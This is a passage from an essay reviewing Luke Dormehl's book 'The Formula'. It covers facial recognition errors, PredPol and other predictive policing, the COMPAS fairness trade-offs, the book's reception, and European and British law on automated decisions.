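Dormehl writes that face recognition algorithms had "in the past" shown higher identification rates for men than for women and for non-white people than for White people. Some tests in the early 2000s found this pattern. But an identification rate is the share of people in a database whom the software correctly finds. It doesn't measure how often the software confuses two different people, which was the mistake in Gass's case.

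In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured false matches and missed matches by 189 algorithms, using more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for White ones. Differences in missed matches were much smaller. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no gap in false matches between Asian and White faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter.

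The software can have both a higher identification rate and more false matches for the same group. It gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match when the score is above some threshold. If it gives higher scores to all pairs of faces from one group, it will find more of that group's true matches and also mistake more of its members for each other. So Dormehl was not necessarily wrong about the early tests, but a reader could easily conclude from his account that the software works better for non-white people, when it falsely matches them more often.

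NIST now tests new algorithms continuously. The best are far more accurate than those of 2019, but many still falsely match elderly women born in West Africa much more often than younger men born in Eastern Europe.

Police have arrested people based on false facial recognition matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, while the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* gives a higher figure. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might have prevented her arrest, but an officer could also have prevented it by comparing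 her with the footage.

### Forecasting where crime will happen

Predictive policing uses records of past crimes to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. PredPol, the best-known company in the field, started in Santa Cruz, California, and began selling its software in 2012. It kept its code secret, but its founders had published the method, which they adapted from research on earthquakes. Benbouzid explains the method in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*.

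An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. Burglaries can behave in a similar way, since a burglar who has found an easy house may come back or try the neighbours. The model therefore adds two quantities. Leaving out a term for the size of an earthquake, the risk at a place with map coordinates x and y at time t is

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background risk, which depends only on the place. The function g is the extra risk from an earlier crime i, based on how far away and how long ago that crime happened. The sum runs over all earlier crimes. Nobody knows which burglaries were "aftershocks", so the program starts with a guess, estimates μ and g from it, uses these to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stabilize. The software then marks the highest-risk squares on a map for police patrols.

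According to Lloyd Downey's review, Dormehl reports that algorithms predicted crime twice as accurately as human experts. PredPol's founders and their colleagues found something close to this in a field trial published in 2015. On each day of the trial in Los Angeles, officers received a map from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random. Across tests in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, the map squares the algorithm picked contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those the analysts picked. With an average amount of patrolling, officers using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, while those using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The random assignment makes this fairly good evidence, although Benbouzid points out in *Who Benefits from the Crime?* that two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, owned shares in PredPol.

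The earthquake mathematics may have contributed little to the result. Benbouzid asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose algorithm had inspired PredPol, to try it on burglary records from Chicago. In the best model, aftershocks accounted for only 1.7 per cent of future burglaries. Marsan doubted that it could do better than a simple "hotspot" map of where crime had been common. The field trial could still be right, because it compared the algorithm with human analysts, and a computer that only counted past crimes consistently might have beaten them too. Marsan also noted that the pattern of burglaries changed between 2014 and 2015, and that burglars, unlike earthquakes, can respond to police patrols.

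Another weakness of crime records is that they omit crimes the police never hear about. In a 2016 simulation for Oakland, California, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed police records of drug crimes into PredPol's published algorithm and compared the areas it selected with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police mainly to poor and largely non-white areas where they had already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would discover extra crimes, the new records raised the algorithm's estimates of crime in the areas it had already selected.

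PredPol answered that it did not use drug offences in its forecasts. This is an important limit on the simulation, because victims usually report burglaries wherever the police are. But some victims don't call the police, because they distrust them or expect no help. Benbouzid therefore worries more about too few police in these victims' neighbourhoods than about too many. Later research on the Los Angeles trial found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts'. This suggests that the software did not make matters worse there, but existing police practice is a low standard of fairness to compare it with.

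One reader, Charlene, objected on Goodreads in 2015 that Dormehl understood bias in algorithms but seemed unaware of it in crime data, and called the chapter on predicting crime "truly horrible". Kirkus Reviews notes that Dormehl says predictive policing needs significant oversight to avoid discrimination. They may both be right, because someone can ask for oversight of a forecast and still trust the records behind it too much. The extract in Slate mentions bias hidden in data, so Dormehl knew of the general problem, but the objection is fair if he did not apply that knowledge to arrests.

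A later check of PredPol's forecasts was much less favourable than the field trial. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5 per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. A low figure is not surprising, because most blocks have no crime during any given shift. A fair test would also need to measure how well a hotspot map did. Still, a patrol officer who followed the software would almost always have found nothing. Plainfield police said they had hardly used it.

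The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Los Angeles had dropped the software in 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year. But the practice has continued into 2026. SoundThinking, which took on Geolitica's engineers and some of its patents, sells software for planning patrols, and the British government is funding a crime-forecasting map that it wants running by 2030.

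### Forecasting who will commit it

Richard Berk's program made predictions about people instead of places. Philadelphia's probation department supervised about 52,000 people and wanted to know which few were likely to kill. Berk trained the program on the records of 30,000 offenders and tested it on 30,000 others. Popp reports that prosecutors had charged 322 people in the test group with homicide or attempted homicide within two years, and that the program flagged 1,764 people, including 137 of the 322.

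About one flagged person in 13 therefore faced such a charge, compared with one in 93 of the whole group. This is impressive for such a rare crime, especially since a standard statistical method flagged only two people and was right about one. But the program flagged more than 1,600 people who faced no such charge, and missed 185 who did. Being flagged might justify an extra visit from a probation officer, but it would be a very bad reason to keep someone in prison.

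The department first tested the gentler use. From about 1,600 people the program had classified as low-risk, it randomly assigned some to much lighter supervision, with 400 people to an officer instead of 150. Over the next year, there was no meaningful difference in reoffending between the two groups. The forecasts thus helped free people from supervision they did not need, a benefit that is easy to overlook when discussing false positives.

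Berk wants to use any information that improves a forecast, and asks critics how many more homicides they would accept to leave some of it out. The department left out race, which had improved the original model only slightly, but until 2016 it kept postcodes, which reveal a good deal about race in a segregated city. Berk also prefers arrests to convictions because they predict better. David Rudovsky, a civil rights lawyer, objects that Black teenagers have more drug arrests because more police work in their neighbourhoods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, Berk (2021) argues that flawed data is the main source of unfairness and that the algorithm itself is faultless. This distinction helps in deciding what to repair, but whoever chose the data is still responsible for that choice.

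### A speed limit in 52 versions

Dormehl's chapter on law is titled "Do Algorithms Dream of Electric Laws?". According to the Booklist review, he warns that algorithms that apply laws are very hard to write because laws are so open to interpretation. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti provide separate evidence for this in their paper "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?". Hartzog and Conti presented it at a 2013 conference on robots and the law, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

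In one experiment, 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to enforce a speed limit, a law that seems to need no interpretation. Each program compared the limit with a sensor's readings of a car's speed during an hour-long commute and issued tickets. The programmers all had the same data, but some of their programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every reading above the limit.

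The programmers had to make decisions that the law had left to police officers. One, described in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), was whether consecutive readings above the limit are one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who speeds for a minute could get 60 tickets or one. A programmer who allows a small margin, as many officers do, might issue none. Some programmers were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent, which explains part of the variation. A third group, given a detailed written specification, produced results that were much more alike. Consistent enforcement is possible, but someone has to settle the meaning of the law before the programming starts, and the specification needs as much public scrutiny as the law itself.

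## How was the book received, and what did it anticipate?

Professional reviewers mostly liked *The Formula*. In Choice, an American magazine for academic libraries, Susan Frey "highly recommended" it for all readers and thought Dormehl's knowledge of philosophy and history raised it above the usual quarrel between humanists and technologists. The reviewer for Kirkus did not sense that Dormehl was trying to sell anything, but called him a "good-sider", someone who on balance likes what algorithms do. Publishers Weekly called the book "fascinating for experts and laymen alike".

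Experts were more critical. Veale, who later became a legal scholar of automated decisions, thought that Dormehl held back his real argument until the last few pages, where it appeared suddenly and he had no room to develop it. Veale particularly wanted more about neutrality, since Dormehl remarks in the conclusion that companies like Google have a strong interest in presenting their algorithms as neutral and objective. He asked how the public can judge such systems when even their programmers cannot properly interpret them. The complaint is fair, because the promise of objectivity is Dormehl's stated reason for capitalizing "The Formula".

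Rob Kitchin, a geographer at Maynooth in Ireland, posted his *Review of The Formula* (2014) on his blog, The View from the Blue House. He enjoyed the book and thought it more balanced than some others he had read recently, but complained that Dormehl raised interesting questions and then skimmed over them. He wanted more on what algorithms are and how organisations use them to sort and govern people.

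The book averages about 3.6 out of 5 stars on Goodreads, from about 630 ratings. One reader complained that Dormehl used "algorithm" as just another word for technology, and gave algorithms the credit or blame for data mining, statistics and the internet. Another, Terry Pearce, objected that Dormehl jumped between algorithms in use and ones that might exist some day, and between algorithms that don't work and ones that people misuse or that support a poor policy.

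Dormehl had expected some of this. He says in the introduction that the book is neither a computer science textbook, which he says others are better qualified to write, nor a history of the algorithm, which he thought would appeal only to specialists. A reader called Sarah took his side and blamed the low ratings on people who had expected a different book. But those people had some reason to expect one, because the publisher's description had promised to explain what algorithms are.

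The defence is adequate for readers who wanted to know how driverless cars work, but not for Pearce, who objects to the argument. Programmers should correct a system that makes mistakes, but making a system more accurate won't help if it is already carrying out a cruel policy accurately. A writer who doesn't distinguish between these problems will find it hard to say what anyone should do.

Dormehl could have satisfied Kitchin without writing a textbook. In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (2014), Kitchin explains how to count Ireland's "ghost estates", the housing developments left empty or unfinished after the crash of 2008. A program can easily search a property database, but someone must first decide how many houses make an estate and how many of them have to be empty. Kitchin uses ten or more houses, with over half of them vacant or under construction. Different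 thresholds would change the count. This short example shows, without mathematics, how human judgement enters a calculation, which is what Dormehl wanted his readers to see.

### What Dormehl took from others

Dormehl's warnings about automated government were not new in 2014. Most of the government cases in the Slate extract appear in the 2008 article by Citron, whom Dormehl interviewed. These include Californians who lost their Medicare cover, voters removed from the rolls without notice, small businesses wrongly barred from government contracts, and a pilot whom officials detained 80 times. Citron also describes a man whom the Federal Parent Locator Service, a system for finding parents who owe child support, confused with someone who owed $206,000. He and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the authorities of the mistake. Dormehl adds the man's name, Walter Vollmer, and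 reports that his wife of 32 years became suicidal because she believed he had been leading a secret life.

Citron's footnotes show that one of the shared figures, the 1,500 airline travellers a week taken for terrorists, is the number who applied for redress each week, saying they were on a watch list by mistake. Some may have been wrong, and other travellers with the same trouble probably never applied, so the true number could be lower or higher.

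Citron also explains how such systems go wrong. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One of them denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law. The state took two years to correct it. Citron argues that the programmers had in effect made new law without the public consultation that normally comes first. Caseworkers reviewed the system's decisions but still let through a vast number of errors. She attributes this to "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it.

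She proposed that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Officials who hear appeals should learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on the computer. She also argued that agencies should not automate any decisions that require discretion.

Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* in February 2014, two months before *The Formula*. He thought that trade secrets and complexity would often defeat demands for transparency, so he proposed that journalists use reverse engineering instead, which means giving a system many different inputs and working out from the results how it behaves. Sweeney had done much the same with names. The method doesn't need the company's permission, but investigators can only learn how the system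 treats the inputs they think to try. Diakopoulos also drew on Citron's article, which his report cites.

Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* followed in January 2015. Pasquale, who then taught law at Maryland, as Citron did, had been working on it for ten years, according to Lawrence Joseph's *Interview on the Black Box Society* (2014), so he can hardly have got the idea from Dormehl. His subject was secrecy and who gains from it, especially in finance, internet search and security. He also described how a biased score can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. If people in one neighbourhood default on loans because lenders charged them unfairly high interest, a new lender sees the defaults, charges high interest again and causes more defaults, which make the original score look accurate.

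Pasquale also said more about solutions, proposing public alternatives to private search engines, banking and credit scores. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Pasquale argued that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and that individuals should be able to challenge the decisions based on them. Slate, which had printed Dormehl's extract in November 2014, said Pasquale's book tackled these dangers more comprehensively than any other to date, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Frank Pasquale unravels the new machine age of algorithms and bots*.

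Dormehl's contribution was mostly breadth. Citron wrote about government agencies, while Dormehl covered benefits systems alongside dating sites, film forecasts and fitness trackers, and argued that the same belief lay behind all of them. He also interviewed many of the people who built the systems. His work reached people who don't read law reviews, as the extract appeared in both Wired and Slate, and The Dish's *Prejudice By Numbers* (2014), a post on Andrew Sullivan's popular blog, quoted it. Much of the passage it quoted was Dormehl quoting Citron. This is evidence that he helped to popularise her argument, but there is no similar evidence that he influenced later researchers or lawmakers.

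### Two ways to be fair

Dormehl describes bias as coming from an algorithm's makers or its data. The later debate added the harder problem that a score can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another, and that satisfying both may be impossible.

The debate grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of the program as part of its series "Machine Bias". Diakopoulos, in *The Algorithms Beat*, calls the analysis perhaps the most striking part of the series. Julia Angwin and her colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per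 cent of the White defendants who did not reoffend.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong comparison. A judge sees the score before anyone knows what the defendant will do, so the judge needs to know how often a high rating turns out to be right. In ProPublica's own data, 63 per cent of Black defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended, as did 59 per cent of White defendants with the same ratings, so by this measure COMPAS was about equally accurate for both groups.

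Both sides could be right because the groups had different overall rates of reoffending. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a program flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 80 |
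| Flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged, as a share of all non-reoffenders | 40% | 10% |

The last row shows the false positive rate. A law-abiding person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

The general rule takes only a few steps. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, r the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, and v the share of flags that are correct. In a group of N people, the program correctly flags prN. For every v correct flags there are 1 − v wrong ones, so it wrongly flags prN(1 − v)/v people. There are (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Therefore

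false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2016. If p differs between two groups while v and r are the same, the false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct or the program flags nobody. If 90 per cent of flags were correct instead of 60, the false positive rates in the example would fall to about 6.7 and 1.7 per cent. One would still be four times the other, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged.

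Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result the same year for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. In each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't. A program can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or it predicts perfectly. Coming close to all three requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect predictions.

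In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so the measures were bound to conflict. Mathematics can't settle which one matters more. The court could raise the threshold for Black defendants until the false positive rates matched, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race and miss more of the Black defendants who reoffend. These figures count new charges, so they have the same weakness as other police records. If the police arrest Black people more readily, a score can predict charges equally well for both groups and still overstate the danger from Black defendants.

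### Looking inside

Dormehl later moved from describing the problem to asking for remedies, and in a 2017 Guardian article he called for AI to be open to inspection. On IRL the following year, he seemed less sure how much inspection would achieve. He said Google guards its search algorithm like missile codes because it is the company's competitive edge, and that even if Google published it, the programmers might not know how the computer reached some of its decisions. He said consulting the public early on wouldn't entirely solve the problem either, since a programmer would still have to interpret their views and turn them into an algorithm. He hoped that people who had grown up with smartphones would understand the technology better, but thought there was "always going to be a degree of bias".

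He was also wary of companies that blame the algorithm. The presenter, Veronica Belmont, had brought up Solid Gold Bomb, a T-shirt business that used a program to complete the slogan "Keep calm and". Some of the results encouraged rape and violence against women, and Amazon suspended the company. Blaming the algorithm is a poor excuse, because people chose the list of words and could have read the slogans before offering them for sale.

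The same episode included a more hopeful case, a program that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about children's welfare are most urgent. It predicts, for instance, how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home later. The county published a list of the data it uses, held public meetings and arranged a separate ethical review, which suggests that public bodies can disclose far more than companies usually do. Erin Dalton, the deputy director of the county's human services department, said that this openness made the program easy to attack, and that critics had nothing to compare it with because nobody else was so open.

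Pasquale had already answered the worry that some systems are too complex to explain. In 2016 he argued that governments can still inspect the input data, restrict where organisations use the system, and regulate the results. A bank's customers don't have to understand the mathematics of a credit score to insist that it leave out their health records.

European law now does some of each. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may use such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

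An obvious way round this was to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This comes close to what Dormehl wanted, and for someone in Gass's position a clear explanation would be more useful than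 the code.

The EU's AI Act goes further by imposing duties before anyone complains. It classes many systems for hiring, credit, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Their makers will have to examine the training data for bias, build in automatic logs, and design the systems so that the people overseeing them can resist automation bias. Citron had called for similar measures in 2008. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, although police may still forecast where crimes will happen.

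Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, lets organisations automate more of their important decisions, provided they tell the people concerned and give them a way to object and reach a human. The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so Derek Mobley's case against Workday relies on discrimination laws written decades before the software.
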